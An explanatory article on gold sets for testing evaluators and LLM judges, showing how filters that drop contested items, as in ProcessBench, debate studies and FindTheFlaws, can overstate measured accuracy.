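# How dropping contested items from gold sets affects measured evaluator accuracy

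## What is a gold set, and what does a consensus filter do to it?

A gold set is a collection of items for which testers treat the correct verdict as known. Each item has a gold label, the single verdict recorded as correct. Testers use gold sets mainly to check evaluators, which are people or AI systems that judge work as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe, better or worse. An evaluator's measured accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the gold label. Many evaluators today are LLM judges, large language models that grade the output of other AI systems, because human graders cannot keep up with the volume.

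Suppose a consultancy has an AI system that drafts several thousand research reports a month, and its staff can read only about one in fifty. The consultancy wants an AI reviewer to mark every report acceptable or unacceptable and stop the unacceptable ones. Before relying on the reviewer for reports that no person will read, it draws 200 reports, has three experts mark each one, turns their marks into an answer key, and compares the reviewer's marks with the key. The reviewer matches the key on 184 of the 200 reports, or 92%. Published figures can be similar. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, human annotators labelled 300 answers from a model as correct or incorrect, and the benchmark's LLM judge matched those labels 92.67% of the time.

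A figure like that is an average over the items in the gold set, so it depends on how items are selected and which ones are dropped.

### From a sample to a set of labels

Builders of a gold set first draw a sample, which should resemble the work the evaluator will later do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends validating LLM judges against human judgements "on a representative sample". For the consultancy, that means drawing 200 reports at random from the month's output, including the awkward ones.

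Several people then label each item without seeing one another's answers. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write professional research reports, ten PhD-level annotators judged whether reports satisfied, partly satisfied or failed grading criteria. Two annotators labeled each of the 3,695 report-criterion pairs without seeing each other's labels or the LLM judges' verdicts. The blinding matters because a second label adds evidence about an item only if it isn't copied from the first. Expert time is expensive, though, and many gold sets are small. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for programmers, treats three experts as the gold standard but recommends having them label only 30 to 50 samples.

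Suppose the consultancy's three experts agree on 140 reports and split two to one on the other 60. A few of those splits will be mistakes, such as misreading a table. The rest are contested items, which competent annotators label differently even when they work carefully. Such items often lie near the border between two verdicts. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a test of whether language models give up a position under attack, most mismatches between a human annotator and the LLM judge were between neighbouring labels, not between "held firm" and "gave way completely".

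### Measuring how far the annotators agree

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. With three annotators, it is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. A unanimous report scores 1, and a two-to-one report scores one third, since only one of its three pairs agrees. The consultancy's raw agreement is therefore (140 + 60 × ⅓) / 200, or 80%.

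That sounds high, but some of it is luck. Two people who tossed coins to choose between two labels would still agree half the time, and if both of them called nearly everything acceptable they would agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators. It takes the agreement they reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance:

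κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are two of the three experts on the 200 reports.

| | Expert B: acceptable | Expert B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: acceptable | 130 | 20 |
| Expert A: unacceptable | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 reports, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each accepts 150, or 75%. If they gave verdicts independently and at random at those rates, both would accept 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and both would reject 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.625. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each expert had accepted only half of the reports, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

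The same gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in real annotation. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish checked 500 sentences in which software had tagged names and dates. They agreed on 414 (82.8%), but kappa was 0.66. Together, these figures imply that they would have agreed on about 49% of the sentences by chance.

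Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales as well as categories, so teams with more than two annotators often prefer it. For the consultancy's three experts, it also comes to about 0.47. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had pairs of researchers record how published papers describe their human annotation. Raw agreement was 79.2% and alpha was 0.585.

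Sources differ on how much annotator agreement is enough. Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61, while Krippendorff treated an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) call such cut-offs arbitrary. They point out that a low value need not mean bad labels, because some tasks have items with no single right answer.

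### Four ways of settling a split

The consultancy still has 60 reports without an agreed verdict, and an answer key needs one verdict per report.

The easiest solution is a majority vote. Each of the 60 contested reports gets the label that two of the three experts chose, and all 200 reports stay in the gold set. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those that had to combine annotators' labels into one, 34% reported majority voting, more than any other method, while the method was unknown for 46%. But the vote hides the experts' disagreement, so a reviewer who sides with the dissenting expert on a contested report gets the same zero as one who misjudges an obvious case.

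Adjudication replaces vote counting with a discussion among the annotators or a decision by a senior expert who looks at the evidence. In *DRBench Pro*, a third annotator went back to the relevant passages of the report. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in research proposals, a senior annotator ruled on every disagreement in the double-labelled portion, and the rulings replaced the original labels. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators answered three separate questions about each of 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work, and they disagreed on at least one question in 62 episodes. They settled all 62 in a meeting, and the published data includes the pre-adjudication labels. Dropping those episodes would have removed more than half of the test set.

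Builders can also rewrite the rules. Before that final meeting, the same two annotators had met to define "compliant with the policy". They decided to judge an episode by its final state, even if the agent had corrected missteps along the way, and each then judged that question again alone. Chrome for Developers likewise tells teams to group the disputed samples, read the experts' reasons and revise the grading rubric until agreement is good enough. This keeps all the items, and some of them really do become clear if the evaluator will also work under the new rules. By contrast, if the consultancy edits a contested report until all three experts accept it, the gold set still holds 200 reports but no longer includes the hard case.

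In practice, teams mix these methods. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds gold sets for LLM judges of AI news reporting. A senior expert rules on each disputed item, and if disputes over one standard persist, the team revises the standard. Where informed people differ at a deep level, which the company calls "reasonable pluralism", it sends the item to a larger panel, with a majority vote as the last resort, and keeps the item in the gold set even if it has to be settled by vote.

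The remaining option is to discard the item. A consensus filter retains an item only if enough annotators gave it the same label, and discards the rest. The discard rate is the share of annotated items that the filter removes. Klie and colleagues found agreement filtering in 9% of the publications that used human annotation, and guideline revision in 10%. They advise builders to find out why annotators disagree before filtering on it, and they prefer better guidelines because filtering can make a dataset less diverse. Their count covers text datasets of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is in tests of evaluators.

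Benchmark builders can remove broken items without applying a consensus filter, which would also remove ambiguous ones. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, 57 of 1,500 items had inconsistent labels after two rounds of checking. A senior researcher removed 21 because the question missed the risk it was meant to test. The other 36 were sound questions that fitted more than one category, and they stayed in with a flag.

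A team can also keep contested items in the gold set and filter them out only when scoring. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them, compares an LLM judge with human labels on a full sample and separately on the items where both human annotators agreed. On the agreed items, the judge matched the humans in 84–96% of cases for most of the coding questions, but in only 44.9% for one with four possible answers. If the contested items had already been dropped from the gold set, only the second comparison would have been possible.

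### Unanimity, k of n, and "unambiguous"

Consensus filters differ in how much agreement they require. A unanimity rule keeps an item only if every annotator gave it the same label. A k-of-n rule keeps an item if at least k of its n annotators agree, such as four out of five. With three annotators and two possible labels, a two-of-three rule removes nothing, because at least two annotators always agree.

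*SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, shows how many items a unanimity filter can remove. Three annotators gave binary labels to 14,000 questions in each of four tasks, and the builders kept every question and used the majority label. Requiring unanimity would have left 10,066 questions in one task and 4,830 in another, discarding 28% and 66% respectively.

Another kind of rule keeps an item only if all raters call it unambiguous. If three experts mark a report acceptable but one of them notes that a reasonable colleague might refuse it, the report passes a unanimity rule but fails this one. An item can also pass this rule and fail a unanimity rule, if the raters all call it unambiguous but label it differently. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle risk, comes close to filtering on ambiguity alone. It dropped 8 of 251 sampled items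 because the scenario was unclear or more than one label was defensible. Of the 243 it kept, 67 had only a two-to-one majority and 11 had three different labels, which reviewers then settled. A unanimity rule would have removed those 78 as well.

Votes identify contested items only roughly. If each expert is equally likely to accept or refuse a report, three experts will still agree on it one time in four (½ × ½ × ½ for each verdict), and it will enter the gold set as if it were a clear case. If a report is perfectly clear but each expert makes a mistake 5% of the time, all three get it right with probability 0.95³, about 86%, so requiring unanimity discards roughly one clear report in seven. Adding annotators lets fewer balanced reports through but also discards more clear ones.

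The filter also distorts agreement statistics. Under a unanimity rule, raw agreement on the retained items is always 100%, however often the experts disagreed before filtering. Kappa or alpha is informative only if it covers all the items that went to the annotators, as in *DRBench Pro*, which reports a kappa of 0.841 for all 3,695 pairs before adjudication.

### Why builders filter, and what happens to the case mix

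A consensus filter is attractive because unanimous labels are less likely to be wrong. Wrong gold labels distort every score that depends on them, and Klie and colleagues cite estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of one widely used dataset and up to 30% in another. Unanimous labels are also harder to dispute, so a developer whose evaluator scores badly cannot easily complain that the key was a matter of opinion. Scoring is simple because each verdict either matches the label or does not, and nobody has to pay a senior expert to adjudicate. Kunilovskaya and colleagues put the staff cost of annotating and adjudicating their gold set at about 6,300 euros for 41 papers.

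But the filter also changes the case mix, the proportions of clear and contested items in a test or in real use. The consultancy drew its 200 reports at random so that they would resemble the month's output, and the experts split on 60 of them, or 30%. A unanimity filter removes those 60, and the remaining 140 no longer represent the month's output. The reviewer's future workload still has the original mix. NAAIMES uses the term external validity for whether results under test conditions carry over to real-world conditions. Here that depends on how the reviewer does on contested reports, which the test no longer contains. If it does worse on those, its accuracy on the 140 overstates its accuracy on the job.

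The consultancy also cannot keep the reviewer from seeing reports that would divide its experts. It learned which reports divided them by paying three experts to read each one, but it wants the reviewer for reports that no expert will read.

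## Which evaluator tests drop contested items, and how many do they drop?

Some published tests of evaluators drop no items when annotators disagree, and one drops about 30% of its items. The discard rate depends on both how much the annotators disagreed and the builders' rule for dropping items, so it should be read alongside that rule.

### Finding the first mistake in a solution

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) tests whether an evaluator can find mistakes in mathematical reasoning. It was built for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people find hard to check. Each of its 3,400 items is a maths problem with a step-by-step solution written by a language model. The evaluator has to name the first step that contains an error or answer that there is none. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n°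 = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but in the third step it replaces cos 208° with cos(180° − 208°), which has the opposite sign, so the gold label is the third step.

ProcessBench already avoids some disputes because its task is to find only the first error in a solution, so no one has to judge the steps after it. For example, if a solution wrongly gets x = 2 and then does valid algebra with that value, people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are correct.

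Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled each solution. If their labels differed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and then a fifth, until three labels matched. If no three of the five matched, they discarded the solution. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Since 3,400 remained, it must have removed nearly 1,500 of about 4,900. The experts disagreed this often even though they had reference answers and solutions, which Zheng and colleagues had supplied because the experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem.

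This rule still keeps many disputed items. If three experts find no error and two find one in step 4, the solution stays in the gold set, labelled as correct. The rule removes a solution only when the experts give at least three different labels, for example two votes for step 3, two for step 4 and one for no error. Like a two-of-three rule, it would remove nothing if only two labels were possible.

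For the solutions they kept, Zheng and colleagues report how many experts it took to get three matching labels.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error: 3 experts | 4 experts | 5 experts | Correct solutions: 3 experts | 4 experts | 5 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
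| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

The first three experts agreed on nearly all the correct solutions to grade-school problems, but on fewer than half of the flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. More than a quarter of those flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed a fifth expert, and would have been removed if that expert had voted differently. Flawed solutions to hard problems were therefore probably the most common kind that the filter removed. This can't be checked, because Zheng and colleagues give a single discard rate for the whole benchmark. The sizes of the four subsets don't help, because they were fixed by design at 400 solutions from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the others.

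Part of the gap between flawed and correct solutions comes from the labeling task. Experts who accept a solution all give the same label, but those who reject it must also agree on the step where it goes wrong, and a flawed Omni-MATH solution has 8.6 steps on average. All five experts may have considered some of the discarded solutions wrong. Those solutions would be uncontested if the experts only had to judge whether each solution was right.

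When the groups in the table are weighted by size, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the retained solutions, or about 46% of all the solutions they labelled. A stricter rule requiring these three experts to be unanimous would therefore have discarded more than half of the solutions. About 15% of the retained solutions have a gold label that two of the five experts did not give.

Zheng and colleagues also removed under 1% of solutions because the experts found no error even though the final answer was wrong. Most were solutions to olympiad-level problems. Unless the reference answer was wrong, at least three experts had missed the same mistake, so agreement did not guarantee a correct label. This check can reveal a missed mistake only when the final answer is wrong, but 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained an error that the experts found. The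 procedure could not reveal any errors they missed in the others.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same task for reasoning in science and logic. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees labelled each solution and gave a reason for any error they marked. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could either accept another label or argue against it. In a second round, they read the counterarguments and decided whether to change their labels. Sun and colleagues discarded a solution for disagreement only if all three labels still differed. They also removed solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. Together, the two rules removed about 15% of the solutions.

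This discard rate is half that of ProcessBench, but the items were not necessarily half as contested. A solution needed only two matching labels to be kept, and the annotators had two chances to discuss their labels before the final count. Some will have corrected real oversights, and others may have deferred to a more confident colleague. In the retained set, all three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of solutions, depending on the subject. These figures come after the discussions and exclude the discarded solutions, so they don't show how often the annotators disagreed at first.

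LSR-Ben also lost a few items because annotators could skip any solution they felt they didn't know enough to judge, and Sun and colleagues dropped solutions that only one person had labelled. They describe this as extremely rare, but in a harder field the same rule could remove many of the items for which people most need an AI evaluator.

### Questions for debate experiments

In the debate method of oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested how often judges pick the right answer on QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges were right 88% of the time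 with debate and 60% without it. LLM judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it.

QuALITY is unusually easy to filter because it comes with detailed records of how people handled each question. One group of crowdworkers answered with as much time as they wanted, and another had only 45 seconds to look at the text. They also rated the questions for clarity. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if it met all five of these conditions:

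1. Every untimed annotator chose the correct answer.
2. Fewer than half of the timed annotators chose it.
3. Every untimed annotator agreed that the question was answerable and unambiguous.
4. The untimed annotators' average rating of how much of the text a reader needs was at least 1.5.
5. The question writer's own answer matched the gold label, which came from the annotators' votes.

The first and third conditions together form a very strict consensus filter, because careful readers had to choose the same answer and agree that no other answer was reasonable. The second and fourth conditions make the test harder by removing questions that people can answer after a quick look or without much of the text. Khan and colleagues wanted questions that were hard enough for a real debate but still had clear answers. Their list of conditions doesn't include the share of questions each one removed.

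The filter therefore drops questions that divided careful readers. The questions it keeps are hard for someone who has not read the story properly, but everyone who had time to read it answered them correctly. The results are good evidence that debate helps a judge who lacks information, but they can't show whether it helps when well-informed people disagree.

Without such a filter, the experiment would have been hard to score. Khan and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater. If both answers were defensible, a judge who chose the one marked wrong would lose a point without making a mistake. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research partly because its ratings let researchers avoid debates about questions that cannot be resolved.

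Khan and colleagues also selected the human judges partly by agreement. Thirty people went through training and a test phase, and 21 went on to judge the debates. To avoid choosing judges by their score against the gold labels, the researchers looked at how well candidates explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another. Selecting for agreement may remove careless judges, but it may also remove judges who notice things the others miss. The 88% comes from the 21 selected judges answering questions on which an earlier group of annotators had agreed completely.

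### Checking an existing answer key

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had new experts check the answers in several existing datasets, to which they added correct and flawed solutions for oversight experiments. One was the Diamond subset of GPQA, 198 high-quality questions in biology, physics and chemistry whose answers are hard to find online. The researchers hired 20 expert validators, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field, to review a worked solution to each question.

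Seven of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond (3.5%) were marked as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the experts who had written them. Several of the seven had been selected for Diamond even though one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt about the answer.

The true number of disputed questions may be higher than seven, because the validators were checking worked solutions that argued for the official answer. A language model had drafted these solutions from the question writers' own explanations. People who read such an argument first are more likely to accept its conclusion than people who answer the question themselves.

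For a set of 319 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues instead had two clinicians answer each question without seeing the answer key, although the clinicians did see a long answer from GPT-4. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 questions (30%), neither clinician gave the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues flagged those as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222. They suggest that both clinicians may have been wrong, the key may have been wrong, or clinicians trained in British practice may have differed from a key based on American practice. The filter removes all three kinds of question, though only a wrong key would be a defect in the gold set.

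This 30% is probably too high for ordinary medical questions. Recchia and colleagues chose questions because they were difficult for GPT-4, and its answer differed from the key on 80% of them. Wrong or debatable answers in a key are more common among the questions on which a strong model disagrees with it.

The discard rate also fell, from about 37% of the first 149 questions to about 25% of the last 170, when Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model had answered only 20% of the set correctly. One clinician began to agree less with the model and more with the key. Whether an item is dropped may therefore depend on the instructions to the annotators as well as on the item.

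In the same data, the filter raises one clinician's rate of agreement with the key from 52% to about 75%. The clinician answered all 319 questions, and by definition none of the answers that matched the key is among the 97 flagged questions, so all the matches are in the retained 222. This is an extreme case, because the clinician's own answers helped decide which questions to keep. An AI evaluator that had no part in the filtering would usually gain less.

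Recchia and colleagues kept contested items in another dataset of 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For surgery and Lojban, two experts examined each sentence. A sentence was labelled flawed if both found a problem, correct if neither did, and "ambiguous" if only one did. Legal sentences had three reviewers and were labelled ambiguous if only one objected. Overall, 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) are ambiguous, and the share is highest in evidence law, at 23%. Researchers can include these sentences, exclude them or score them separately, and so measure how much the choice affects measured accuracy.

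The dataset has a similar flag for questions with doubtful official answers. One Lojban expert challenged 18 questions because both available answers broke certain rules for building sentences. The other expert replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking those rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were clearly better than the alternatives. Recchia and colleagues kept all 18 and marked them, along with two medical questions whose best answer was not among the options.

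### Judging what AI agents did

In tests of AI agents, annotators often have to judge behaviour in a situation that the test only partly describes. The risk benchmark *AURA-Eval* dropped eight items from the sample it used to compare its LLM judges with people. In four of them, the scenario contained no clear request from the user, and the builders also removed these scenarios and others with the same problem from the benchmark itself. In three more, the agent's action fitted several descriptions, such as asking for confirmation or proposing an alternative. In the last one, annotators could defend more than one answer about how well the agent had recognised the risk.

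The first four items gave the agent no clear request, so neither its action nor a verdict on that action is very informative, and removing them does little harm. The other four are closer to the contested items that an evaluator will meet in use. But the eight together made up 3% of the sample, so they could not have changed the results much.

A later exclusion in *AURA-Eval* had a larger effect. The paper compared the human labels with the most common verdict from a panel of five LLM judges, and left out the 17 items on which the panel tied. Sixteen of the ties were on how well the agent had recognised the risk, which was also the question human annotators disagreed on most. All three annotators agreed on 41 of 82 items for that question, compared with 70 of 84 on whether the action was safe. The panel matched the human label on 76.5% of the 226 items without a tie. Counting each tie as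 a miss would lower this to about 71%, and would lower the figure for risk recognition from 68% to 55%.

Ties do not have to count as misses. A panel could pass tied items to a person, which may make it more useful than an evaluator that always gives a verdict. The 76.5% would then describe only the items the panel decides, so users would also need to know how many it passes to a person.

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, began with items that have no single right answer. They looked for vague or incomplete clauses in Amazon's returns policy and built 40 customer requests around them. For example, the policy accepts products in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define that phrase, and one customer wants to return headphones after testing them for two hours. An AI agent handles the request, and an LLM judge scores the conversation and the outcome.

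Borkakoty and colleagues used a kind of reverse consensus filter. They ran the same model three times on each of 60 candidate requests, kept all 35 that produced different outcomes, and added only five of the 25 that didn't. Three human experts then marked every outcome they considered plausible for ten of the final requests. These ten had an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes each, and the experts disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of them.

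Borkakoty and colleagues needed one score per question to check the LLM judge. Human annotators rated 29 conversations from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the agent followed the policy and whether its replies were the right length. Two annotators rated 15 of the conversations, and only one rated the other 14. On those 15, the two annotators gave the same score 23% of the time and were within one point of each other 72% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was slightly below zero, so their agreement was no better than chance.

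For the 15 conversations with two annotators, the gold label was meant to be a consensus that the annotators reached with an adjudicator. But in about 75% of the disagreements, the adjudication did not explicitly settle the score, and Borkakoty and colleagues used the higher of the two. For the other 14 conversations, the gold label was one annotator's score. Given how often two annotators differed, a second annotator would probably have chosen a different score for many of them.

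The LLM judge matched these gold labels exactly 45% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. Its scores were on average 0.33 points higher than the labels. Because the labels used the higher score in most disagreements, the gap would be larger if the judge were compared with the average of the two annotators. *DRIP-R* discarded no contested conversations, but the gold labels alone don't show which scores were disputed.

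Borkakoty and colleagues take the low agreement between annotators as a sign that the cases themselves are ambiguous, though they acknowledge that the sample is small and the scales are subjective. The scales may explain much of the disagreement, since people can differ by a point about whether a reply was too long even when the returns policy is clear. The ratings of plausible outcomes are better evidence of ambiguity because they concern the decision itself.

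### The rules side by side

The table gives the share of items that each test removed or set aside because of disagreement or ambiguity. It leaves out the tied verdicts in *AURA-Eval*, because those came from LLM judges.

| Test | Annotators per item | Rule | Discard rate | Are the discarded items released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3 to 5 experts with doctoral-level maths | Keep if three labels match | About 30% | Not in the benchmark |
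| LSR-Ben | 3 people with bachelor's degrees | Keep if two labels match after up to two rounds of discussion | About 15%, including wrong answers in which annotators found no error | Not in the benchmark |
| Debate questions used by Khan and colleagues | Groups of timed and untimed crowdworkers | Keep if all five conditions hold | Not given with the conditions | They remain in QuALITY |
| GPQA Diamond, as checked by Recchia and colleagues | Expert validators, who reviewed a worked solution | Set aside if a validator disputes the question writer's answer | 3.5% (7 of 198) | They remain in GPQA |
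| Medical questions from Recchia and colleagues | 2 clinicians, plus the answer key | Set aside if neither clinician matches the key | 30% (97 of 319) | Yes, with a flag |
| Law, surgery and Lojban arguments from Recchia and colleagues | 2 or 3 experts | Keep every sentence and label disputed ones "ambiguous" | None (18% labelled ambiguous) | Nothing discarded |
| *AURA-Eval*, human-labelled sample | 3 | Drop if the request is unclear or several labels are defensible | 3% (8 of 251) | The four unclear scenarios are not in the benchmark |
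| DRIP-R, conversations for checking the judge | 1 or 2 | Keep all, using adjudication or the higher score | None | Nothing discarded |

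## Why do competent annotators disagree about the same item?

ProcessBench dropped about 30% of its solutions because its expert annotators could not agree on them. In some cases, an annotator may have overlooked an error, which can be corrected so that the item stays in the set. Other solutions may have had two reasonable readings. Correcting the labels would not resolve that kind of disagreement, and an evaluator will encounter similar solutions in use.

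### Five sources of disagreement

Even careful annotators lose attention at times. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true once and false the next time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency comes from wavering on close calls rather than from carelessness.

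Annotators who are paying full attention can still disagree when an item lacks context. Asked whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive, one person may imagine sincere thanks and another sarcasm, because the words fit both readings.

Competent annotators also disagree when their instructions are vague. Suppose the consultancy asks its experts to mark reports acceptable or unacceptable, without telling them how to mark one that reaches sound conclusions but leaves out a source. Each expert will make up a rule, and the rules will differ.

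Annotators who interpret the instructions the same way can also apply different values or professional standards. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The British-trained clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* may have disagreed with an American answer key for a similar reason.

Finally, annotators disagree about some items because nobody yet knows enough to show who is right. Suppose a report forecasts that a new type of battery will halve in price within ten years. Two experts may know the same studies and agree on what "well supported" means, but still disagree about whether the forecast is well supported.

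The usual remedies are to collect more labels, write clearer rules or hire better experts. Each reduces some of these sources of disagreement but does little for the others.

| Source of disagreement | More labels | Clearer rules | Better experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips of attention | Outvote most slips | Help little | Make fewer slips if they take more care |
| Missing context | Show how people fill the gap | Help if they state what to assume | Help only if they know the context |
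| Vague criteria | Show the split but don't remove it | Remove much of it | Help little, because they must guess too |
| Values and professional standards | Show the split but don't remove it | Can impose one standard, though people may still reject it | Help little if they trained in different traditions |
| Edge of present knowledge | Show the split but don't remove it | Can add a label such as "not yet known" | Help only if someone already knows the answer |

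In practice, these sources of disagreement overlap. For example, an expert who is unsure what a criterion means is also more likely to answer differently on a second reading.

### Splits that persist with many raters

The best evidence on whether more labels settle a disagreement comes from natural language inference. In this task, annotators read one sentence, assume it is true, and decide whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). An evaluator makes much the same judgement when it checks whether a source supports a claim in a report.

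In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true. Removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also rescaled the ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

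If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around one true value and form a single hump. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by setting aside ten ratings for each pair and fitting two curves to the rest, one limited to a single hump and the other allowed several. A second hump that appeared by luck would not have helped predict the ratings they had set aside. Where the two curves differed, the one with several humps usually predicted those ratings better.

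Most pairs had a single hump, but in 20% of pairs, a second hump carried more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a second experiment to test whether raters disagreed because isolated sentences lack context, and found that raters disagreed more when they saw more text. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for full sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. For example, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group ruled picnicking out and a smaller group stayed neutral.

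This is weak evidence against supplying context. The researchers acknowledge that long passages are more tiring to judge, and the paragraphs were just the text around each sentence, not context chosen to answer the question that divided the raters. The consultancy could do better by finding out what information its experts were missing and supplying it.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from two widely used collections, SNLI and MNLI. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They also relabelled 1,532 items from a third collection, where the task is to pick the likelier explanation of a story. To screen out careless workers, they first gave candidates a test of five easy items, and about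 40% of those applying for the SNLI and MNLI work failed it. They then mixed more easy items into the work and blocked people who did badly on them.

Two of the SNLI items originally had the same vote, three for entailment and two for neutral. For one, raters judged whether a person described as gliding with a huge parachute is falling to safety. The 100 new raters split 50–50 between entailment and neutral. For the other, they judged whether a woman described as being on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, and 93 chose neutral while seven chose entailment. Overall, the new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

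Sampling noise doesn't explain the 50–50 split. Suppose 90% of all suitable raters would choose one label and 10% another. Five raters drawn at random would still split three to two about 8% of the time. But among 100 raters, the number who choose the more popular label has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 3, so it will nearly always be between 84 and 96. An even split is practically impossible unless the wider group of raters is also closely divided.

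Nie and colleagues checked this by having a second group of 100 people label 200 random items from each collection. They compared the two groups' label splits on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Guessing that every label was equally popular would have given distances of 0.38 and 0.30.

The majority label was less stable than the split among labels. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items but only 86% of the MNLI items. When 100 people divide almost evenly, the next 100 may favor a different label, which would change a gold label based on the majority.

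ChaosNLI can't show how common such items are, because Nie and colleagues deliberately picked items that had already divided people. Having 100 labels per item also doesn't rule out a cause that affects every rater. Both studies gave crowdworkers short instructions, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept theirs light to get natural judgements. They accept that stricter rules could control some of the disagreement they found.

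### How much of the variation is error?

Some labels in a persistent minority may still be mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by asking annotators to judge reasons as well as labels. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labeled 500 of the MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations in total.

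At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense as a reason for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, the first sentence describes Jesuits in Asia who made little effort to convert local people, and the second claims that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation may have been meant for another item. In the second round, all four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

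Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. The 500 items began with 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of these (14.7%) turned out to be errors. The remaining 749 labels average 1.5 per item, so a good deal of variation survived. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations of their own that annotators had rejected.

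The 14.7% figure understates how much of the disagreement was error, because it also counts the one label that an item has even when everyone agrees. If every item kept at least one label, the number of labels beyond the first fell from 378 to 249. By that count, about a third of the variation was error and two thirds was not.

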